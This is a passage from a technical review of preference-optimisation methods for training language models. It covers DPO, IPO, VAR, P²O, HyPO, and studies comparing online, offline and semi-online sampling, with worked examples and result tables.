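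With $\beta=0.5$ the target is 1. Even if B wins every comparison, its odds grow only by a factor of $e$, which raises its probability from 10% to 23%. The loss rises again if the model increases the odds further. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also credits the squared loss with keeping the policy close to the reference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three actions and one preference label for each pair. DPO put all its probability on the winning action however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They did not train any language models.

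IPO also has a different optimum from RLHF. If the data showed the true 73% preference for B, IPO would raise B only to 15%, so the same $\beta$ constrains the model more than in RLHF. IPO's optimum also depends on which responses the data contain, as the formula in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. A good response gets a lower $p(y\succ\mu)$ if most of the responses it is compared with are also good.

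### Fine-tuning with reward weights

Du and colleagues use the closed form more directly. Their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), minimises the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the model, which reverses the order of the two distributions in ordinary RLHF. The average now runs over responses from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but weighting responses from the reference policy gives the same average:

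$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Maximising the right-hand side is ordinary fine-tuning with more weight on better responses. In the example, 90 of 100 reference responses would be A, with a weight of 0.61 each, and 10 would be B, with a weight of 4.51 each. The total weights are 55 for A and 45 for B, so a model fitted to the weighted data gives B a probability of 45%.

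VAR's weights are all positive, which Du and colleagues consider the key to stability. If a response had a negative weight, the loss would fall without limit as the response's probability approached zero. They direct this criticism at DPO and A-LoL, but it doesn't fit either exactly. DPO's loss cannot go below zero, though it can still push a rejected response's probability towards zero, and A-LoL discards responses with negative advantages. The drawback of positive weights is that VAR can only make the model imitate a bad response less, while DPO actively makes the response less likely.

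VAR still needs a value for $Z$. For each prompt, the software takes the eight responses in a small batch, most of them written for other prompts, and computes

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}e^{r(x_i,y_j)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i).$$

This estimate is crude. If the prompt's own response is by far the most likely of the eight, its term dominates the sum, and dividing by $\hat Z$ cancels most of the reward's influence on the weight. Du and colleagues also tried an estimate based on eight reference responses to each prompt. It took more computation and gave almost the same average score on four benchmarks (68.3 against 68.4), so the precise value of $Z$ seems to have mattered little in that test.

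The derivation assumes that the reference policy generated the training responses, but the experiments used existing datasets. With such data, VAR moves the model towards the distribution of the data, reweighted by reward. If A and B appeared equally often in the data, the model would give B a probability of 88% instead of 45%. DPO would still reach 45%, given enough comparisons, because it learns from the preference between A and B, not from how often each appears.

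The main experiments trained Llama and Qwen models on OffsetBias, a dataset of 8,500 samples designed to counter common biases in reward models. The models were then tested on the Helpful and Harmless conversations, where VAR had a higher average reward than DPO in 19 of 20 comparisons. During training with three Llama models, DPO's validation reward fluctuated more and tended to decline from early on, while VAR's rose gradually and levelled off.

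This comparison favours VAR, because the reward model that scored the test responses also set VAR's training weights, whereas DPO did not use it. However, VAR also did better when GPT-4o compared responses from three already-aligned Llama models with the preferred responses in the data. On helpfulness, the models won 64%, 77% and 78% of comparisons after VAR, and 32%, 63% and 52% after DPO. On a separate set of benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 61.8 to 68.4 after VAR and fell to 57.4 after DPO, but VAR reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to 74%.

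Du and colleagues also compared VAR with GRPO.

| Model | Method | Average reward | Time for one pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 68.2 | 2 h 54 min |
| Qwen2.5 3B | VAR | 67.3 | 42 min |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO, after supervised fine-tuning | 60.3 | 3 h 8 min |
| Llama 3.2 3B | VAR | 61.5 | 37 min |

VAR trained four to five times as fast as GRPO and reached a similar reward. On the Llama model, GRPO needed supervised fine-tuning first to train stably, but VAR did not. One pass over the training data took only slightly longer with VAR than with DPO (32 minutes) or ordinary fine-tuning (28 minutes). VAR computes its rewards before training starts, so these times probably don't include that step.

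### When the data miss a response

Both approaches can fail if a good response is missing from the data. If a developer samples ten responses from the reference policy in the example, there is a 35% chance that B never appears. VAR would then imitate only A and push B's probability towards zero, although the best policy would raise it to 45%. DPO would compare A only with itself, which gives no gradient, and B would stay at 10%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves more generally that DPO does not change the likelihood of a high-reward response outside the data. A model that samples during training would produce B about once in ten tries at first, and training with an accurate reward model would make B more likely each time it appeared.

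Real language models are less predictable because all responses share the same weights, so an update on one response changes the probabilities of others. The DPO loss does not directly limit these side effects. As *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, a policy can minimise the loss by matching $\pi^*$ on the data while behaving arbitrarily elsewhere.

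*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this failure with three responses. Suppose there is also a response C that the reference policy never gives, and that DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.05 too low. The difference between them is still right, so the loss is as low as it can be. But with $\beta=0.5$, the probabilities of A and B are each about 9.5% too low, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. Since the reference probability of C is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A neural network never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the real penalty would be finite, though possibly very large.

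In practice, several teams have found that DPO can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so some responses outside the data must become more likely. Song, Swamy and colleagues show that this can be useful if the model generalises well, because the added probability may go to a response better than any in the data. If the model generalises badly, the added probability may go to a worse response.

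They state the assumption behind offline training as a coverage condition. For a dataset sampled from the reference policy, there must be a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for all prompts and responses. If DPO's implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, its policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without this condition, there is no guarantee at all. A reference policy that gives some response a probability of one in a million makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least a million, so the guarantee can be very weak even when it holds.

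Online RLHF needs coverage only for policies near the reference policy. It measures the KL penalty on the model's own responses, so the penalty reflects probability that moves to C as soon as the model samples C. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy for that reward model has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference policy. Coverage near the reference policy still matters because the reward model has also learned from a fixed set of comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how new rounds of sampling can improve coverage as the policy improves.

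### A trust region for offline training

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of DPO. Repeated updates on the same pairs can move the model far from where it started, and DPO doesn't limit how far one round of updates can move it. The paper's method, P²O, adds a limit using PPO's clipped ratio.

For each batch, P²O saves a snapshot of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and makes three updates. Let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses divided by their probabilities under the snapshot, and let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be DPO's implicit rewards. The loss is

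$$-\log\sigma\Big(\min\big(\rho^+h^+-\rho^-h^-,\ \text{clip}(\rho^+)\,h^+-\text{clip}(\rho^-)\,h^-\big)\Big)$$

plus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy. The clip keeps each ratio between 0.85 and 1.15. If $h^+=0.2$, $h^-=-0.1$, $\rho^+=1.5$ and $\rho^-=0.8$, the first expression is 0.38 and the second is 0.315, so the smaller, clipped value counts.

Clipping may be a weaker limit in P²O than in PPO, where the advantage is a fixed number. In P²O, $h^+$ and $h^-$ change with the model, so a clipped term still has a gradient unless the implementation treats them as constants.

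A variant, PKTO, builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), an offline method that compares each response with a baseline rather than with the other response in a preference pair. The baseline rises as the model drifts from the reference model, which is meant to stop the implicit rewards from growing without limit.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters, using 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each of three datasets. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the preferred response had the higher implicit reward, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models write. P²O or PKTO had the best accuracy, or tied for it, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But P²O scored well below DPO on one dataset with the two larger models (63% against 77%, and 73% against 80%). With 100 test pairs, differences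 of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The table shows how far the smallest model, GPT-2, had drifted by the end of training on the Helpful and Harmless data.

| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.0% | 1.13 |
| IPO | 48.7% | 0.87 |
| KTO | 52.7% | 2.76 |
| P²O | 54.7% | 0.87 |
| PKTO | 59.3% | 0.41 |

P²O drifted less than DPO but no less than IPO. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues turned off P²O's clipping, its KL divergence jumped to about 61 and accuracy fell to 48%. They conclude that clipping is the essential stabiliser. But DPO has no clipping, and its KL divergence reached only 1.13 on the same data, so clipping seems mainly to limit an instability that P²O's ratios introduce.

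The number of updates per batch mattered just as much. Accuracy rose from 51% with one update to 56% with three. With five, it collapsed and the KL divergence exceeded 60, although the theory had predicted that about 6.7 updates would be best. This training involved no sampling, so reusing a batch too often can destabilise offline training too.

Clipping also doesn't solve the coverage problem, because it applies only to responses in the data. Suppose those responses hold all of the model's probability and each becomes 10% less likely. Every ratio is 0.9, which is within the allowed range, but 10% of the probability has moved to responses outside the data. After ten such rounds, with a new snapshot each time, 65% would have moved. An exact KL penalty would discourage this shift, but estimating it properly requires samples from the current model.

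Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), by Song, Swamy and colleagues, trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss. It still samples from the current model, but only to estimate the KL penalty, so nobody has to score the samples and no reward model is needed. When summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

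## Are methods without sampling more stable, and what do they give up?

Training without sampling avoids the noisy gradients and the feedback loop of on-policy training, but it isn't reliably more stable. Offline runs can drift towards responses that nobody has judged, and response quality can fall as training goes on. In the most closely controlled comparison, offline runs also produced worse responses than online runs that had drifted equally far from the reference policy. For some weaker models and some kinds of task, however, a fixed dataset written by other models works better than fresh responses.

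### How both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on how much the probability of the preferred response grows relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though 14% of the total probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

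Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain how training can get there. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The derivatives of the DPO loss $L$ satisfy

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

When the preferred response has a probability of 5% and the rejected one 1%, the loss is five times as sensitive to a change in the rejected probability as to the same change in the preferred one. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit (if $\beta<1$) and the derivative for the preferred response approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting good responses and only suppresses bad ones. Because both responses answer the same prompt, they often share words and patterns, so suppressing one tends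 to make the other less likely too.

These derivatives overstate the imbalance because training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal and opposite, and both shrink as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. Yan and colleagues also find in an appendix that the gradients for single tokens are similar in size. The overlap between the responses is therefore probably essential to the explanation.

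They reproduced the pattern with a small neural network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the ten never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when both responses in a pair started fairly likely, at 12%, as they would if the model had written them. However, the network trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, while DPO usually makes only one pass over its data.

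### Training on the model's own responses

Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 billion and 33 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. They varied the source of the responses in each preference pair. For the models' own responses, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem before training, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on the same answers because it wrote too few good ones itself. The outside responses were the dataset's solutions (preferred) and answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (rejected). All the runs were offline, with no sampling during training.

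The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4 on two sets of test problems, MATH and SuperCLUE-Math.

| Preferred / rejected responses | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Own / own | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Solutions / own | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Own / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
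| Solutions / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Training on a model's own responses gave the best result in every column, with one tie. The smaller model usually ended up worse than before training when the pairs included any outside responses. The larger model improved on MATH regardless of the data, but mixing its own responses with outside ones lowered its SuperCLUE score by 5 to 7 points.

The run on the model's own responses was also the only one in which the preferred responses became less likely. For the smaller model, their average log-probability per token fell from −0.918 to −0.968. That drop makes a 200-token response about 22,000 times less likely, yet the model improved. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not a reliable sign of failure, because the result depends on which responses become more likely instead.

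Yan and colleagues found signs of instability in DPO. They trained the 33-billion-parameter model with DPO and a reward model of the same size on the same preference data, then tested how often each picked the preferred response. The reward model's accuracy rose smoothly, while DPO's fluctuated. In a second pass over the mathematics data, DPO reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, a sign of overfitting.

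Some of this can be fixed without sampling. Using a slightly lower $\beta$ for rejected responses than for preferred ones (0.08 versus 0.1) slows the fall in their likelihood. This raised the larger model's scores from 29.9% to 30.1% on MATH and from 80.2% to 81.2% on SuperCLUE. Training can also include an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, which keeps pushing up its likelihood after the DPO gradient has faded.

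PPO still did better than DPO on six of seven measures when Yan and colleagues trained the larger model to write poems and slogans. For example, 82% of PPO's poems and 75% of DPO's followed the required tone pattern. But PPO used a different loss and a separate reward model as well as fresh samples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling.

### Changing only the source of the responses

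Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, came closest to removing sampling without changing anything else. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and replaced human judges with a large model, as Gao and colleagues did in their over-optimisation experiment. This 11-billion-parameter "golden" judge relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and comparisons from Chat Arena, where users rate two chatbots side by side.

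The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these pairs. The online runs first used the pairs to train a smaller judge, also with 770 million parameters, to predict the golden judge's verdicts. The policy then generated two new responses to each prompt, and the smaller judge labeled one as better. Both kinds of run started from the same fine-tuned policy.

The design gave offline training two advantages. The offline runs learned from the golden judge's own verdicts instead of a smaller model's predictions of them. Tang and colleagues also tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two run lengths for the offline runs, but only one combination of these settings for the online runs.

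The study measured how often each policy beat a fixed opponent, according to the golden judge, and plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. On all four datasets, both online and offline training improved the policy at first and then made it worse, so over-optimisation occurred even without sampling. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often, and their best checkpoints were better on every dataset. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

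Online and offline runs can drift equally and still need different amounts of compute. An online run made 4,000 updates with 32 prompts each and two responses per prompt, so it generated 256,000 responses. The experiment measured only one of the four kinds of instability, so we can't tell from it whether offline runs collapse less often or vary less between seeds.

Offline training did teach policies to tell better responses from worse ones, which is what its loss optimizes. When Tang and colleagues used the policies to predict which response in the dataset was better, the offline ones were right 60–70% of the time, and the online ones less than half the time. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Accuracy was also only weakly related to win rate among the offline policies, so making a policy better at telling responses apart may not make it write better.

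### Does the order of the samples matter?

Online training might do better simply because it uses more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses from an online run, along with the smaller judge's label for each pair. When they trained a new policy on these pairs in the original order, it performed about as well as the online policy. Sampling during training therefore helps only by supplying suitable responses at the right time.

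They then shuffled the pairs. The new policy trained on the same responses with the same labels, but after a full shuffle an average pair was about 1,300 updates away from the version that generated it. Full shuffling did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, except Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Performance dropped visibly only when the order changed a lot. This fits the staleness experiments, in which slightly old samples worked nearly as well as fresh ones.

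Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated a fixed dataset with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, but offline training on it barely improved the starting policy. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The responses' closeness to what the model currently writes seems to matter more than their quality.

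The loss also matters. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the better response, not to make the worse one less likely. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but shuffled online data now did about as well as fresh data. Noukhovitch and colleagues found the opposite: imitation worked poorly with old samples, while online DPO worked well. The results may conflict because Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal drift, where a slow method can look good, while Noukhovitch and colleagues compared them after equal numbers of updates, where the same method can look bad.

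### Moving probability quickly

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argue that a method does well if it can move probability quickly to good responses. They say it can do this by sampling from the current policy or by using a "negative gradient", which makes bad responses less likely. PPO and REINFORCE do both, DPO uses only the negative gradient, and fine-tuning on preferred responses does neither.

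A simple example shows why repeated sampling helps. Suppose the starting policy gives a good response 1% of the time. For each prompt we draw two responses, keep the better one and train the model to imitate what we kept. The good response appears among the kept ones with probability $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%. If we train only on this fixed dataset, the model stays at about 2% however long we train. If we sample again after every round, the probability after $n$ rounds is

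$$p_n=1-0.99^{2^n},$$

which is 15% after four rounds and 92% after eight.

Methods with a negative gradient, such as DPO, can also make a rare good response likely without new samples. If the good response's reward is 1 higher than the bad one's and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the good response's odds by $e^{10}$, which raises its probability from 1% to more than 99%. Unlike imitation, DPO doesn't depend on how often the good response appears in the data.

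Tajwar and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation trains the policy to cover every good response in the data, while on-policy reinforcement learning and some losses with a negative gradient can concentrate on a few good responses, which is faster. They found that on-policy sampling and negative gradients each help, and work better together. Both matter most when the reference policy rarely produces good responses. If it already produces them often, offline fine-tuning can be enough.

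In this account, on-policy training is fast because it concentrates on a few responses, which is the same narrowing its critics complain about. This helps if those responses are the best ones, but does harm if the reward model has overrated them.

### Is judging easier than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that the advantage of online training is puzzling, because the reward model is trained on the same comparisons as DPO, so its scores for new responses add no information about what people prefer. The paper also proves that fitting a reward model and then maximising the RLHF objective gives the same best policies as DPO if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, the policy can represent the ideal solution, and training finds the optimum. Under these conditions, both methods find the reward that best explains the comparisons and return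 the best policy for it.

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* nevertheless found a gap between offline and "online" DPO. Each run trained a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with the same DPO loss and settings. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO. At the start of each "online" run, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and training used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a pair. The paper's table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three seeds.

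| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| DPO on new samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new samples from that model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The original dataset contained summaries from many different models, and this partly explains the gap. When offline DPO was trained instead on comparisons between the fine-tuned model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, it did about as well as training on a round of new samples from the same model. A further round of samples from the DPO-trained model still helped. Yan and colleagues and Tang and colleagues also found that data from the starting model works well for the first stage of training.

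*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that more sampling helps because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. For example, it is easier to notice that a summary has missed the main point than to write a good summary. A reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by that rule. DPO must learn to write directly from the comparisons, so it must search many more possible policies with the same data.

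Several results support this idea. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the policy's own size did. The advantage of new samples also nearly disappeared in two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and the win rate rose only from 21.9% with offline DPO to 23.2% after another round of sampling. In the second, the reward measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden human-written one. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and another round of sampling scored 0.352.

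The results of these two tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave a model little room to drift, so fresh samples would matter less even if judging were no easier than writing. In the hidden-summary task, a reward model that can't predict the hidden text will give poor labels, and sampling more responses won't improve them.

Label quality also can't explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling result. Their online and shuffled runs used the same labels from the same judge, but the shuffled runs usually did worse with the IPO loss. A better judge and a closer match between the model and its training data therefore seem to be separate advantages.

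If much of the benefit comes from a separate judge, an offline method could use one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) test this idea in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the fixed comparisons, then uses that model's estimated probabilities alongside the original verdicts as labels for DPO. Unlike verdicts alone, these probabilities set a finite target for the gap between the implicit rewards. In their experiments, DP3O performed nearly as well as DPO with repeated rounds of sampling and took about 42% less training time. However, they compared it with a few rounds of sampling, not with continuous on-policy training.

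The argument that sampling adds no information applies only when the judge has learned from the same data, since a judge with outside knowledge does add information. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for predicting the structure of a protein, with a limited number of accurate scores available. With 100 scores, the two did about equally well. With 1,000, the online version reached an average similarity to the true structure of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 for every number of scores tested. Mathematics with verifiable rewards resembles this case more than ordinary RLHF does, so sampling may be more useful for mathematics.

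### When fixed data works better

Sun and colleagues, who blame the instability of on-policy methods on noisy gradients, also tested whether fresh data is always best for DPO. They trained five models for two rounds each. In each round, the model trained either on fixed responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset or on fresh responses it had generated just before the round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

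| Model | Start | Fixed | Fresh | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then fresh | Fresh, then fixed | Fresh, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

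In the first round, Llama 3, the strongest model at the start, gained three times as much from fresh data as from fixed data, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from fresh data as from fixed data. After one round on fixed data, fresh data worked much better for Zephyr too. The other three models did better with fixed data in every comparison, but their win rates are so low that differences of a point or less mean little.

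Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere to learn what people prefer. Once it writes reasonably well, it benefits more from high-quality responses. They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, written by Llama 3, whose responses were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama 3 data raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 data added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Zephyr's own fresh responses added 12.5, so something besides quality also mattered in the second round.

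One proposed way to choose between fresh and fixed data is to have the preference model compare the policy's responses with those in the fixed dataset for each prompt. The developer then trains on whichever set wins more often. With DPO, this picked the better data in every case but one. After Zephyr had a round of training on its own responses, the method selected fresh data, but fixed data worked better.

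Fresh data also led to the worst failure in the study. With SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, Llama 3's score rose to 28.9% after a round on fixed data, then fell to 12.7% after a round on fresh data. With DPO, the same two rounds raised the score to 40.6%. Whether fresh data helps or hurts can therefore depend on the loss.

The weak-model results fit the point in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that online preference training is limited by what the model can produce. If good responses are extremely rare, sampling won't find them, but a dataset written by stronger models can supply them. So Tajwar and colleagues' advice to sample when good responses are unlikely applies only if those responses are still likely enough to turn up.

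### Differences between tasks

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) found that the better source of data also depends on the task. They used DPO to train two models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, either on the model's own responses, sampled once before training, or on responses from other models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on the model's own responses gave a higher win rate than training on other models' responses, by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding. Other models' responses did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Response length did not explain the difference. Li and Khashabi suggest that the model's own data helps most when an answer is objectively right or wrong, while open-ended tasks benefit from more varied responses.

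These differences largely cancelled out in the overall results on AlpacaEval 2.0. A half-and-half mixture did better than either source.

| Training data, from UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.4% | 8.5% |
| Other models' responses | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| Own responses | 27.3% | 15.2% |
| Half of each | 29.4% | 20.6% |

The mixture also beat HyPO, which scored 27.9% and 18.1%. HyPO is a hybrid method that samples during training only to estimate the KL penalty. All of Li and Khashabi's own data came from the starting model, so this experiment can't show what continued sampling would have added. It does show that a study of mathematics could overstate how useful a model's own responses are for the open-ended requests common in RLHF.

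### Larger and later models

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data closed much faster on two of the three tasks. Larger policies may therefore be less affected by badly timed samples, as they were in Noukhovitch and colleagues' staleness experiment. The smaller judge stayed at 770 million parameters throughout, and Tang and colleagues expect that a larger one would improve the online results and widen the gap with offline training again.

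The largest policy in these studies has 33 billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues did not use it to compare online and offline training with the same loss. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain for the largest current models. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence about the gap, since a developer with a large budget may accept a high cost for a small improvement.

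Offline training remains attractive when each sample is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it for research agents, where one attempt at a task can take many steps. Before DPO begins, the fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst, giving about 21,000 training pairs. The method still needs sampling, but only once. The pairs come from the model that DPO starts from, which was the best source for offline training in Yan and colleagues' tests.

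## Can sampling be done less often or in the background?

A model can train well on responses it generated tens or even hundreds of updates earlier, so sampling can happen in occasional large rounds or run on other processors while training continues. Neither arrangement necessarily reduces the number of responses the model must generate. Most of the savings come from waiting for long responses less often, copying weights less often and keeping more processors busy. How old the samples can be depends heavily on the loss function, and nearly all the evidence for using very old samples comes from tasks with checkable answers.

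### Refreshing the samples every few updates

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the new weights to the sampling software. Copying after every update gives online DPO, never copying gives offline DPO on the starting model's own responses, and the researchers call everything in between semi-online.

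The preference task used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. In the mathematics task, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a random correct response with a random wrong one. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and GPT-4o's verdicts on two benchmarks of user requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. (Two column labels in the paper's preference results appear to be swapped, judging by a later table, and the AlpacaEval figures here correct for that.)

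| Training | Updates between copies | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never copied | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

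On AlpacaEval, copying the weights every 10 updates closed 93% of the gap between offline and online DPO. The Arena-Hard results are less clear because they depend on the judge. The same model scored 7 points below online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but the two scored almost equally (59.4 and 60.1) with an older GPT-4 judge.

The preference runs are the cleaner test because their DPO runs all used the same settings and a fixed reference policy. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs also replaced the reference policy with a newer version of the model from time to time, and the offline run did not. Those updates could explain part of their advantage.

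An interval of 100 updates worked in mathematics but was too unstable on the preference task, where each update used 32 prompts and 100 updates covered the full set of prompts about three times. Old samples may destabilise RLHF more than they destabilise training on checkable answers, but the two tasks also used different optimiser settings and KL coefficients, so the kind of reward may not be the reason.

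Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO diverge suddenly, and two of their remedies did not involve fresher samples. In mathematics, online DPO tended to collapse into very short responses when the reference policy stayed fixed, and updating the reference policy made this less likely. Raising $\varepsilon$, a small constant in the usual optimiser, Adam, also made collapses rarer. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus $\varepsilon$, so a larger $\varepsilon$ shrinks the steps it takes on small gradients. If a gradient is steady at $10^{-6}$, Adam takes 99% of a full step when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but only 1% when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$.

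They did not measure how much time semi-online training saves. The preference runs lasted 1,500 updates, so an interval of 10 means 150 rounds of sampling instead of 1,500, each ten times as large. The model writes the same number of responses, but training waits for the longest response in a round only a tenth as often.

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) is meant to provide some of the benefit of fresh pairs without new sampling. It gives more weight to the pairs in a fixed dataset that the current model would be likely to generate. Like preference distillation, which improves the labels on a fixed dataset, it cannot supply a good response that the dataset lacks.

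### Sampling and training at the same time

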